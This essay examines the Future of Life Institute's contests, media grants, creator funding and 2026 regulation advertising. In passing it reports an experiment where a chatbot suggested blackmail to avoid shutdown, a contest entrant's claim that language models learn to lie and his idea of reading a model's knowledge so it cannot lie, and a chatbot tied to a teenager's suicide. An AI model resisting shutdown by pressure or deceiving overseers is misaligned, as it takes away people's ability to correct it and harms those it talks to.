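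Jackson Wagner defended the contest in the same discussion. He argued that every highly ambitious company starts with a plan that sounds like unlikely science fiction, and that a detailed story can work as a goal even if it is a poor forecast. He then entered the contest and became a finalist. In the world he imagined, governments make better decisions with the help of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He conceded that he had made it sound easy to persuade governments to adopt these markets.

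Wagner also read his rivals' work, and in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, written before the results, he recommended a polished world by a team of seven, evidently the Cambridge group, and the wilder one that came first. He wrote that many finalists were gloomy about big corporations and the climate but didn't seem to realise that controlling AGI is difficult. FLI had asked them about this, so a prize and a good question weren't enough to get expert thinking from people new to the subject.

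Other entrants had no complaint about the rules. David Wood, who blogs as dw2 (2022), in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, called them "attractive".

### *To Light*, the winning world

Mako Yass, a programmer from Auckland who had studied logic and linguistics, entered the contest because he had seen people call its rules impossible to meet. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, a podcast episode about the world he submitted, he said he thought "they had a really good point", but that their argument had holes.

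Yass shared the critics' view of AI. He expects that engineers who keep training more powerful systems will suddenly have one that sets its own goals and that they can't turn off. FLI's rules set the ending, a peaceful world with safe AGI, and he had to work out how people could get there.

In *To Light*, researchers learn to read what an AI system knows directly from its inner workings, bypassing the part that talks to people. This lets them find out what the system expects to happen without giving it a chance to lie. Yass calls this "demoncatting". If a laboratory reported that its new system expected humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release, Yass thinks this would frighten governments far more than any theoretical argument, enough for them to join a single worldwide alliance to build AGI under strict security.

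Virtual reality makes the alliance easier. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90 per cent of waking hours wearing light VR glasses, and researchers meet people from rival organisations as easily as their own colleagues. Yass doubts that anyone could run an arms race under these conditions.

After the alliance succeeds, drones shaped like doves deliver a free pill that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's resources. People can move their minds into a more durable form, and some go to live in huge structures around the sun. FLI had asked for a world that wasn't dystopian, so Yass had little room for a villain. He based the conflict on a small minority who refuse the pill and die. The others try to persuade them but leave them free to choose.

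The rules helped Yass think of a possible solution to the rivalry between countries. Before the contest, he had seen none and could only hope that companies would behave well. He credited the challenge and the prize for the idea, though he didn't know whether it would work. This is close to what FLI had hoped for, but Yass is only one of 352 participants.

The test is the weak point. Yass said that reading a system's real expectations might be very hard with large language models, because they learn to lie before they learn to care about the truth. The alliance also depends on governments cooperating after a frightening result, when they could instead race to build a safer system before their rivals do.

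FLI's rule that 2045 should remain recognisable had the least effect. The podcast's host called Yass's world one of the most complete transformations among the entries, and it seems to retain little of today's uneasy balance between the US, the EU and China. The Cambridge team's *Core Central* also strains the rule. In its *Imagine* episode on the team's world, FLI asks whether a single AI system for the whole planet would lead people beyond nation states. The judges seem to have valued imagination above strict adherence to the rules, which suited a contest meant to produce surprises.

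### A podcast, a script contest and a course

FLI had talked about giving the winning worlds to screenwriters and film-makers. In 2023 it made a podcast itself, *Imagine a World*, in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed the creators of eight worlds, the same number as had won first, second and third prizes. On the series page, *Imagine A World*, FLI says that it doesn't endorse any one idea and wants listeners to ask whether they would like to live in each world. FLI needed this disclaimer because the eight worlds differ too much for one organisation to support them all.

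The podcast's audience may have been small. Zencastr, one of the sites that carries it, shows 78 plays for the episode with Yass and 33 for the one on *Core Central*, though these figures probably leave out listeners on Apple, Spotify and YouTube.

In 2022 FLI ran the BlueSky contest for professional writers with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health & Society, the University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters. The organisers asked for the first episode of a television series set in a future that most people would like to live in. Nearly 100 writers sent scripts, and Oriana Schwindt won with a murder mystery set in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania. Her premise is easier to imagine on television than most of the worldbuilding entries, perhaps because a murder provides a plot without spoiling the utopia.

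FLI later gave the Foresight Institute $247,000 for a worldbuilding course, at least twice what it had paid in prizes for the original contest. The institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* introduces the course, which is free on the teaching website Udemy. The guest lecturers include Aguirre, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the historian Ada Palmer, whose *Terra Ignota* novels were one of Yass's main influences.

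The course was meant for newcomers, particularly those without technical jobs, rather than for people like the contest's critics. In the EA Forum announcement, elte wrote that it probably offered few new concepts to people who already worried about AI. The course is a reasonable response to what Wagner had noticed among the finalists, because people who have studied AI this way are less likely to overlook the problem of controlling it.

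### From imagining good futures to explaining a danger

FLI's next large contest, Superintelligence Imagined in 2024, had a very different question. Entrants had to help an audience understand "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?", in any medium they chose, according to the brief, Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined*. The second half of the question assumes a threat, and nobody could win by arguing that superintelligence would be harmless.

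The lead organiser announced FLI's Superintelligence Imagined contest with five prizes of $10,000 in Future of Life Institute's *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), and FLI later added a grand prize of $20,000. The contest drew more than 180 entries, according to the results page, Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), and the nine judges also picked seven honourable mentions. The grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI their villain. FAD Magazine quotes Aguirre, one of the judges, calling art a powerful tool for educating a public at risk from "Big Tech's out-of-control race".

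The 2025 contest was narrower still. FLI offered more than $100,000 for digital media about Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, which argues that governments should stop companies from building AGI and superintelligence, and that people should develop AI tools they can control instead. On the contest page, FLI tells entrants to explore or illustrate the essay's "key messages".

| Contest | What entrants had to make | Prize money | Entries | Prize money per entry |
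|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | A good world in 2045 that has AGI | $70,000–$120,000 | 144 | $490–$830 |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | A work explaining superintelligence and its dangers | $70,000 | over 180 | under $390 |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Digital media on the essay's messages | over $100,000 | – | – |

The Institute first used its contests to explore a question and later used them to promote its answer. In 2022, every entrant had to assume that people had built AGI and were better off. Three years later, entrants had to convey Aguirre's argument against building it, though a world without AGI would have broken the first of the 2022 rules.

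FLI had changed its mind about how urgent the danger was, and its contests changed with it. A narrow brief is also easier to judge, because judges can tell whether a video explains an argument correctly, but nobody can check a timeline to 2045. The 2024 contest was cheap too, at about $5,400 for each of the 13 works that won a prize or an honourable mention. A narrow brief also gives FLI back much of the control over the message that it gave up in 2022, since it is much less likely to produce something like Yass's alliance, which FLI hadn't thought of and didn't have to agree with.

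Open-ended worldbuilding has continued at Foresight, partly with FLI's money. FLI has given Foresight's Existential Hope programme two grants, $1 million listed in Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) and $485,000 listed in Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026). In 2026 Existential Hope ran a worldbuilding challenge open only to people who had taken the course. It judged worlds on imagination, ambition, coherence and hopefulness. The top prize was $5,000, a quarter of what Yass had won, and five others received $1,000 each.

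## Paying other people to make media

FLI pays grant recipients in advance, rather than for finished work as it does in its contests. This is the only practical way to support something like a daily news site, but it means FLI has to trust the recipients. FLI has given $8.3 million to a news organisation that its chair, Tegmark, founded and ran. It offered $100,000 to the foundation behind a far-right outlet in Sweden, then withdrew the offer. It has also supported a programme that helps pay for reporting on AI, and since 2025 it has funded online creators who explain the dangers of AI to their followers.

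### The steps of a grant

A media grant usually begins with a call, in which the funder describes the work it wants and who may apply. Funders also consider unsolicited proposals and approach people they already know. After selecting proposals, a careful funder checks who runs the applicant organisation, what it has published, and whether anyone at the funder has a personal tie to it. A contract then sets the amount, purpose and payment dates, and should specify who makes the final decisions on content. Finally, the recipient tells its audience who paid, and a US charity lists its larger grants on its Form 990.

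FLI described its own procedure in January 2023, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023):

1. FLI receives a proposal.
2. It evaluates and vets the proposal.
3. It decides that it intends to make the grant.
4. It tells the applicant so.
5. It investigates the applicant further, which it calls due diligence.
6. It sends a binding contract for the applicant to sign.
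7. It pays.

FLI notifies successful applicants at step 4, before it has finished its checks. The list does not include disclosure to the audience or a check for ties between the applicant and FLI's directors, although FLI's board has a separate conflict-of-interest policy.

FLI handled these steps very differently in the four cases:

| | Improve the News | Nya Dagbladet Foundation | Tarbell | Digital Media Accelerator |
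|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money from FLI | $8.3 million, 2021–2023 | $100,000 offered in 2022, never paid | $150,000, 2024 | $100,000 a month planned |
| How it began | No public call known | Applicant's proposal | No public call known | Open application form |
| Who controls the content | Its own editors | – | Journalists and their editors | The creator |
| Where FLI's role is visible | Tax returns, one grant page | A Swedish county's files | Grant page, Tarbell's list of funders | The creator's own disclosure |

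### Improve the News, a charity run by FLI's president

The Improve the News Foundation publishes Verity, a free news site and app without advertising. For each story, Verity's staff separate "facts" from competing "narratives". In a dispute about what happened, they count a claim as a fact if sources on opposite sides, such as CNN and Fox News in a story about abortion, agree on it. According to Verity's *FAQs*, the site draws on about 5,000 publications and uses AI to help draft its stories, which people then review and edit.

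Verity also uses ChatGPT to score each publication from 1 to 5 on two scales, one from left to right and the other from critical of the US establishment to supportive of it. Staff check a random selection of the scores.

None of this obviously favours FLI's views on AI, and a site that presents both sides of every dispute seems poorly suited to propaganda. But its editors choose which stories to cover and which narratives to present as the main ones, so they have some influence over how readers see a debate about AI regulation.

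Verity grew out of a research project that Tegmark led at MIT, and the foundation dates from October 2020. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) names him as the foundation's founder in his biography. Tax returns collected by Siviq list him as its unpaid president every year from 2020 to 2023, working five hours a week in 2020 and two hours a week from 2021. Give Freely, a charity database, names only one other officer for 2022, the treasurer, Meia Chita-Tegmark. She and Tegmark, who are married, therefore ran the charity while holding two of the five board seats at FLI, which was funding it.

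| Year | Grant from FLI | Improve the News's total revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | $3,250,000 | – |
| 2022 | $2,950,000 | $2,950,000 |
| 2023 | $2,100,000 | about $5.9 million |
| 2024 | none | – |

The 2021 figure comes from Intellispect's copy of FLI's tax return for that year. The second grant matches the foundation's 2022 revenue to the dollar, which confirms its date and suggests FLI supplied all of that year's income. The third grant dates from 2023, according to Grantable's figures.

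Lucido's *Improve the News Foundation* lists revenue for 2023 that is about $3.8 million more than FLI gave. Lightcone probably made up most of the difference, since it gave Improve the News $8.0 million over 2023 and 2024. The two charities' grants total $16.3 million, more than a hundred times what FLI's grant page lists for Tarbell.

These grants were also a large share of FLI's giving. In 2021, Improve the News, which FLI's president ran, received 96 per cent of the $3.37 million that FLI gave to US organisations, excluding the money for its donor-advised fund. In 2023, the charity received 78 per cent of FLI's grants to charities, excluding the grant to Lightcone.

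There are reasonable arguments for the grants. Tegmark took no salary from Improve the News, and of all FLI's media spending, the grants are probably the closest to the roadmap that Buterin thought he was supporting. But those arguments would have been more convincing from directors with no part in the project. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark could have left the decision to the other three directors, and may have done so, but there appears to be no public account of how the board voted.

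### How the filings describe the relationship

FLI described the purpose of its first grant to Improve the News as "improved truth-finding tools". In the grant purposes that Kindora lists, FLI called Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation "a related organization to FLI". It did not describe Improve the News that way in any of the three grants.

FLI was probably entitled to leave it off. On a Form 990, two charities normally count as related if one controls the other or the same people control both, and two of five directors are not a majority. But readers of the grant list alone will not learn that FLI's president was on both sides of the transaction.

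ProPublica flags FLI's 2022 tax return with "Reported conflict of interest transactions" but doesn't explain which ones. They could involve Improve the News or something else, such as the $91,827 that FLI paid Chita-Tegmark that year. Something else is somewhat more likely, because FLI also funded Improve the News in 2021 and 2023, and ProPublica has no such flag for those years. Schedule L of the 2022 return, where charities describe dealings with insiders, should identify the transactions.

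On its 2024 return, which Siviq also reproduces, FLI stated that all its directors file yearly disclosures, that the whole board reviews them, and that it had identified no conflicts of interest that year. FLI made no grant to Improve the News in 2024, so the statement doesn't cover the earlier grants.

FLI published a page about the $3.25 million in April 2024, more than two years after the grant. The page, the Future of Life Institute's *Improve the News Foundation* (2024), describes the money as general support, which Improve the News could spend on any of its work, and doesn't mention Tegmark. Verity calls itself "an independent news organization" in its FAQs and attributes its funding to "the generous support of its donors". It refers readers to its About page and tax returns for details.

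Neither organisation hides Tegmark's position. Verity's profile of him, which links to its stories about him, identifies him as president of both FLI and Improve the News. But someone reading a Verity story about an FLI campaign has no particular reason to look him up, so it would be much more useful to state his roles in the story itself.

The profile could also cause a problem because Verity plans to score public figures on how often their predictions come true. If it scores all those on its site, including Tegmark, its staff will be scoring their own president.

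### The offer to Nya Dagbladet

Markus Andersson, a former leading member of a far-right party, founded the small Swedish news site Nya Dagbladet in 2012. Expo, an anti-racist magazine in Stockholm, calls the site pro-Nazi and has strong evidence. In an editorial on Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, Andersson disputed that six million Jews had died. Before the 2022 election, another editor urged readers to vote for the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement. The site also promotes "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that each ethnic group should live in its own territory.

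In 2022 the site's editors asked FLI to fund a media project. The main events were:

- **1 August 2022:** The editors held the first meeting of the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which was to receive the money.
- **August:** Tegmark signed a letter promising $100,000 once Swedish officials had registered the foundation.
- **Early September:** Officials in Dalarna County doubted that the foundation's own money, about $9,500, was enough. Andersson told them about the American grant. They replied that they couldn't count money it had not yet received.
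- **20 October:** The county registered the foundation.
- **November:** FLI told the foundation that it would not get a grant, according to FLI.
- **15 December:** Expo asked Tegmark about the grant. He replied, "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." When Expo showed him his letter, he stopped answering.
- **23 December:** FLI's lawyers wrote that its board had decided against the grant before Expo got in touch.
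- **13 January 2023:** Expo published its article.
- **18 January:** FLI published a long explanation and apology.

Expo found the letter because Andersson had given it to the county, where it became a public record. Otherwise the offer might never have become known, because a charity's Form 990 does not show offers that the charity withdrew before paying.

### Had FLI approved the grant?

FLI calls the letter a non-binding statement of intent. It says the proposal reached step 4 in August, failed at step 5 in November and never got to the contract. When VICE World News wrote that FLI had revoked a "grant agreement", FLI objected that it had never sent one.

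FLI is probably right about the law. US courts have sometimes enforced a promised gift when the recipient relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, and Andersson relied on this one in his dealings with the county. But the county disregarded it and registered the foundation anyway, so he would have struggled to show a loss. Neither he nor the foundation is known to have made a claim.

The wording of Tegmark's letter is more awkward for FLI. He wrote that FLI "has approved a grant" and intended to pay it promptly after registration, and he mentioned no further checks. Andersson had good reason to think the decision was final, and Tegmark's denial in December contradicted the letter. The denial may have been careless rather than a deliberate lie. If FLI had already withdrawn the offer, there was no longer an approved grant, and FLI says that Tegmark's mother died on the day Expo wrote to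 him.

The date of the withdrawal matters because it shows whether FLI's own checks or a journalist stopped the grant. FLI and its lawyers say the decision came before Expo's first email. FLI's message to the foundation would have settled the question, but FLI did not publish it with its explanation. Andersson refused to talk to Expo or VICE, so the recipient has neither confirmed nor disputed FLI's account.

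### FLI's explanation and its new checks

FLI blamed the mistake on weak initial vetting. It wrote that the site played down its extremism, and that people now use labels such as "far-right" so freely that FLI hadn't taken them at face value. FLI had also liked the site's opposition to nuclear weapons in Sweden. It found the word "ethnopluralism" only in its later checks.

This is a better explanation for a hasty mistake by an American grants officer than for one by Tegmark, who is Swedish and signed the letter himself. Expo reported that he was one of three people on FLI's grants team. His brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, wrote regularly for Nya Dagbladet, and the site carried episodes of Shapiro's podcast, on which Tegmark had been a guest. FLI answered that the site never paid Shapiro and that the proposal included no money for him. That addresses the suspicion that he would have profited,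 but not whether he introduced the editors to FLI or whether FLI trusted them more because of him. Shapiro declined to tell Expo whether he had been involved.

In its first check, FLI had classified the site as right of centre "with an establishment-critical slant". Verity rates news outlets on the same two scales, though FLI didn't say whether it had used Verity's method. The scales are a poor way to screen grant applicants, because an ordinary conservative site that distrusts the government could easily get the same two scores as a site that questions the Holocaust.

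In its apology, FLI wrote that "Our due diligence worked, but not as early as it should have", and regretted that it might have damaged its supporters' confidence. Some readers had found an earlier FLI statement on the EA Forum too mild, and on 16 January FLI added a sentence calling Nazi and pro-Nazi groups "despicable". One commenter on the forum version of FLI's explanation thought that some critics owed FLI an apology for seeing bad intentions in "a simple (albeit dumb) mistake". Others still wanted to know how a letter announcing an approved grant could be only a statement of intent.

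FLI announced that more people inside FLI would review proposals, along with outsiders where appropriate. It would also ask for more information about an organisation, its staff and its history before moving a proposal forward. This second change directly addresses what went wrong, because FLI would learn more about applicants before telling them to expect money.

FLI limited the extra questions to organisations that were "not already well-known to FLI" and not clearly above suspicion, as major universities would be. This is a sensible way to save time, but it exempts Improve the News, which FLI's president ran. The checks protect FLI from unfamiliar applicants with something to hide, but a funder also needs a safeguard against its own directors' enthusiasm. The Nya Dagbladet affair suggests that FLI needed both, since Tegmark had a family connection to the site and too little information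 about it.

### Tarbell and its firewall

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, pays for reporting on AI. Its best-known programme is a 12-month fellowship that places early-career journalists in established newsrooms, according to a donation site's profile, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News have taken fellows. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

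FLI's tax return for 2024 lists $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including Tarbell, but gives no breakdown. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), a page on its website, gives the amount for Tarbell as $150,000, or 6 per cent of that payment. This is consistent with Tarbell's own report of receiving between $100,000 and $1 million from FLI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also dates FLI's support to 2024.

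According to FLI's page, the money was for Tarbell Grants, which pay established journalists for particular reporting projects, not for the fellowship. The argument over Tarbell has mostly overlooked this. The difference isn't absolute, because money is easy to move around within an organisation. But $150,000 would have covered only a small part of 16 fellows' salaries, and Tarbell's largest donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

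The argument began in late 2025, when Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. FLI was one of the groups in the story. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a Semafor article, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that a programme with money from FLI had paid the reporter. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection.

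OpenAI was right on the narrow point that NBC's readers should have known from the start that a group in the story helped fund the programme that paid its author. According to Tani, OpenAI's complaint concerned the funding, not the reporting, and the company declined to discuss it with him. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the story instead of answering it.

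Tarbell says it keeps a strict "firewall" between its donors and its fellows' work. Fellows take their assignments from editors at the host newsroom, and Crosson says that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Tarbell also says it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

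A firewall of this kind can stop donors from changing a story, but they have already had an effect before there is a story to change. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, points out that Tarbell exerts its influence when it chooses the fellows. Tarbell also increases the amount of AI reporting, because a newsroom short of money will find it hard to turn down a free reporter who covers only that subject. FLI's own grant was for reporting on "current & future harms from AI", which sets the subject but not the conclusion. The suggested topics include lobbying over AI policy, so a journalist could in principle use the money to investigate FLI's lobbying.

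The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tries to show that the funding affects the coverage. The newspaper reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But its examples also include deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which AI reporters everywhere cover and which have little to do with FLI's fear of losing control of AI. The Examiner doesn't report how the fellows' stories compare with those that other AI reporters wrote for the same newsrooms over the same months, which would be a fair test. Tani found that some fellows had written favourably about AI or critically about Anthropic, but still advised editors to be cautious about accepting reporters whose pay comes from a group with a point of view. Semafor itself briefly had a Tarbell fellow, and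 ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

OpenAI pays news organisations too. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported on the company's support for local journalism and its licensing deals with publishers. Axios disclosed in the article that OpenAI was helping to fund Axios' expansion into several cities, and said that it has editorial independence, which is much the same assurance as Tarbell gives. NBC added a disclosure to its own story only after OpenAI complained.

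### The Digital Media Accelerator

FLI paid for online videos long before it had a programme for them. Besides its early work with MinutePhysics, it funded videos on nuclear winter and the ozone layer by the related channel MinuteEarth. It later worked with the channel Pindex, as it announced in its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!*. FLI picked these channels itself, whereas any creator can apply to the accelerator it launched in 2025.

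In its call *Digital Media Accelerator*, the Future of Life Institute asks for people who already have a following or a strong idea for reaching new audiences. It especially wants creators who will cover AI safety regularly. Its examples include a series of YouTube explainers, a daily TikTok news account, a newsletter about safety research, and a few videos on jobs for an education channel.

Paying established creators can bring a campaign group a much larger audience than its own channel does, as it did for ControlAI, a British group that also campaigns on AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 drew just over 8,000 views, while a single video that it paid another channel to make with it drew 1.6 million.

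Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told the Inquirer in April 2026 that the accelerator had funded 30 projects. FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, according to the application form. If it had done so for a year by then, the projects would have received an average of $40,000 each. FLI also makes larger grants for similar work outside the accelerator. FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists $250,000 to encourage storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

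FLI is looking for a particular message. It opens the call by describing AI companies as "recklessly racing" towards systems they can't control, and proposes AI tools that people can control instead. In September 2026 it gave priority to videos about the industry's "race-to-replace" and a "more pro-human path", about harmful incidents, and about how people could lose control of AI. "Pro-human" is also the name of FLI's political campaign. A creator who thinks FLI exaggerates the danger could apply, but would have little to offer on these topics.

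Unlike Tarbell fellows, creators also work without editors, and they depend on attracting viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told an audience of creators about his video on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The Inquirer doesn't connect Spartz with FLI's money, but any creator that FLI funds faces the same temptation to choose the more alarming title.

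A sponsored creator doesn't have to agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, whose science channel made a paid video with ControlAI, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us".

FLI requires every creator it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". That improves on the 2023 list of steps, which didn't include disclosure. But the wording allows a creator to either say FLI's name aloud at the start of a video or put it at the bottom of a written description that few viewers open. FLI would make the rule much stronger by specifying where the notice must go.

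It's also hard to check whether creators comply. FLI doesn't name the recipients on the accelerator's page, and Cumming gave no names with the figure of 30 projects. An outsider who searches for videos that credit FLI will find only the creators who followed the rule, and would need a list of everyone FLI has paid to find the others.

FLI's tax return for 2025 may supply part of that list. It should name any creator's US company that received a grant of more than $5,000. For grants to individuals, a charity reports only the number of recipients and the amount. If FLI pays creators under contracts for services, the return will name only its five highest-paid contractors. FLI's audited accounts show that its spending on "contracts and awards" rose from $1.2 million in 2024 to $2.0 million in 2025. Payments to creators could explain part of the increase.

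## Buying advertising for AI regulation

FLI controls the script and placement of the advertisements it buys, whereas the creators it funds choose their own words. As a charity, it must follow tax rules on what it asks for in those scripts. Its largest publicly announced campaign, Protect What's Human, began in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. Around the same time, FLI organised a declaration that brought together unions, churches and political groups from left and right in support of the same cause.

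### What a charity may say in an advertisement

Issue advertising argues for a policy in general terms. A few words can turn it into lobbying, or into campaigning for or against a candidate, and so change how much a 501(c)(3) charity may spend on it:

| Invented closing line | Category | Limit for a charity |
|---|---|---|
| "It's time to regulate AI." | Issue advertising | None |
| "Tell your senator to vote for the AI Safety Bill." | Lobbying | Limited |
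| "Senator Smith sold out to Big Tech. Remember that in November." | Opposing a candidate | Forbidden |

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, and no law gives a percentage. A charity can instead choose a dollar limit, which lets it spend on lobbying 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the $500,000 after that, and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity reaches that total when it spends $17 million a year, and FLI spent more than that in 2025 even without counting its grants.

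Only a quarter of the allowance, or $250,000 at most, can go on "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to put pressure on legislators. For a charity that has chosen the dollar limit, an advertisement normally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it does all of the following:

1. It refers to specific legislation, either a bill or a definite proposal for one.
2. It takes a side on that legislation.
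3. It encourages people to act, for example by asking them to contact a legislator or giving them a phone number.

"Hands" is one of the two main advertisements in Protect What's Human. Combs reports in *'Protect what's human'* that the narrator says "our hands built America" and that the same hands must build what comes next. The ad closes with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI." It is issue advertising because it expresses an opinion about regulation but isn't about a particular bill and doesn't ask viewers to contact anyone.

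A stricter rule applies in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill. During that period, a mass-media advertisement on the bill's general subject usually counts as lobbying if it mentions the bill or urges people to contact legislators about the subject. "Hands" does neither, so FLI could probably have run it even then without it counting as lobbying.

FLI put $1.2 million into North Carolina alone, nearly five times the most that a charity under the dollar limit can spend on grassroots lobbying in a year. If FLI had ended "Hands" by asking people to call a senator about a bill, it would have had to shrink the campaign drastically or pay for it some other way. The rules give a charity a strong reason to be vague, because it can spend without limit on telling people that AI needs regulating but very little on telling them which law to ask for.

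Schedule C of FLI's tax return shows which of the two lobbying limits the organization has chosen and how much of its spending it counts as lobbying.

### Future of Life Action and Research

FLI also has a related organisation, Future of Life Action and Research, which operates under looser rules. Longterm Wiki's *About us* entry, which cites FLI's own page of that name, describes it as FLI's "501(c)(4) advocacy arm". Section 501(c)(4) of the tax code covers social welfare organisations. They can lobby without limit and can support candidates as long as this isn't their main activity, but their donors get no tax deduction. Many US charities have a sister organisation of this kind. Future of Life Action and Research could legally run the version of "Hands" that names a bill.

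The organisation doesn't seem to have done much by the end of 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's accounts, it owed FLI $2,883 for wages and other shared costs, about enough to pay one person for a week or two. Aguirre was on its board. It could have had its own money and staff, which its tax return would show, but FLI launched Protect What's Human under FLI's name. Its most likely purpose is to do lobbying that would take FLI over its limit.

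FLI may not have been close to that limit. Longterm Wiki gives its lobbying spending as $360,000, without saying for which year.

### Marketing spending from 2023 to 2025

The audited accounts for 2023 and 2024 and for 2025 have a line for marketing and communications, which grew sixfold in two years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marketing and communications | $960,938 | $1,861,938 | $5,794,889 |
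| Share of all spending | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| Share of spending other than grants | 13% | 18% | 30% |

In 2025 FLI spent more on marketing than on its staff, who cost $5.0 million. Lightcone supplied nearly all the money.

None of these totals is for advertising alone. On its finances page, the Future of Life Institute calls the same $5.8 million "Media and outreach", which could include public relations, polling and work on its websites. That line leaves out grants to outside media makers and the wages of FLI's own communications staff, which FLI lists separately. A contract with a film company could be under "contracts and awards", which came to $2.0 million in 2025, or "legal and professional", which came to $4.4 million. The three lines total $12.2 million. FLI spent less than that on media under these headings, because some of it went to lawyers, but the true figure could be well above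 $5.8 million.

FLI tripled its marketing spending in 2025, the year before it launched Protect What's Human. Some of that money may have paid for preparing the campaign, since the advertisements were ready by early February 2026. FLI will record the cost of airing them in its 2026 accounts. It probably won't publish those until mid-2027, because the auditors signed the 2025 accounts in June 2026.

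Before 2026, FLI's campaigns tended to concern one kind of AI or one danger. In 2024 it joined other groups in a campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people. The groups wanted lawmakers to act against the whole supply chain, including the companies whose AI models make deepfakes possible, not just the people who create the fakes. FLI's accounts don't show what it spent on that campaign, but its entire marketing budget that year was less than a quarter of the ceiling for Protect What's Human.

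### "Hands" and "Wisdom"

*Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced the Protect What's Human campaign on 9 February. The campaign started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial "six to seven figure" investment in each state. FLI wanted to take the argument about AI out of Washington and Silicon Valley, and noted that several of the five states were considering AI laws.

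All five states were also due to elect a US senator in November, and in four of them the sitting senator was not running again. FLI didn't give this as a reason, but it complained in the announcement that ordinary people's views were "missing from the 2026 election conversation" and promised to show how policymakers were at odds with their constituents. A charity can legally advertise in a state with a close election, but naming a senator who was on the ballot would be much riskier, particularly in the last weeks before the vote.

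The campaign's two main advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", last 60 seconds each. Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, describes farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, children riding bikes and parents talking to their children. The style is closer to a bank or pickup truck commercial than to FLI's three earlier films about killer drones and nuclear war. "Hands" is about work. "Wisdom" seems to be the one about growing up, in which the narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator adds that machines can't raise children and that "we should have a say".

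The script's history is poor. The narrator says that tools made people stronger and faster "but they never replaced the people who held them". Farming is an especially bad example. In 1900 about two in five American workers were on farms, and machines have helped cut that to fewer than one in fifty. FLI could answer that those workers' children found other jobs, whereas AI might eventually do the other jobs too. Aguirre made this argument to Cardinal & Pine, and it is a serious one, but it is different from claiming that tools have never replaced anyone.

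The campaign has two main spokespeople. Aguirre explained the policy in interviews, telling Cardinal & Pine that people had "a year or two to get a handle on things". Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She sued Character.ai, the company behind it, and Google in the first US lawsuit of its kind, which was later settled. Garcia had also testified to Congress. She can speak about harm that has already happened, and viewers who would distrust a physicist's forecast may well listen to her.

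### Jobs, children and dignity instead of extinction

FLI exists to reduce extreme risks, and four months before the campaign it had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the advertisements are about jobs, childhood and dignity. FLI changed its website in a similar way. In one version of its page for people who want to help, FLI warns that "Uncontrolled AI could soon disempower humanity". In what is presumably the newer version, headed with the campaign's slogan, *Protect what's human*, it writes that companies are building uncontrollable systems "designed to replace humans". Both versions mention loss of control, but readers can more easily picture being replaced.

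There are good reasons for the choice. People can judge for themselves whether a chatbot is a suitable friend for a child, but they have to trust experts about superintelligence. Some policies would also help with both kinds of danger. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the "bare minimum" was independent safety testing before a company releases an AI system, much as drug companies test medicines. A government that set up such testing to find out whether chatbots encourage suicide could also use it to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

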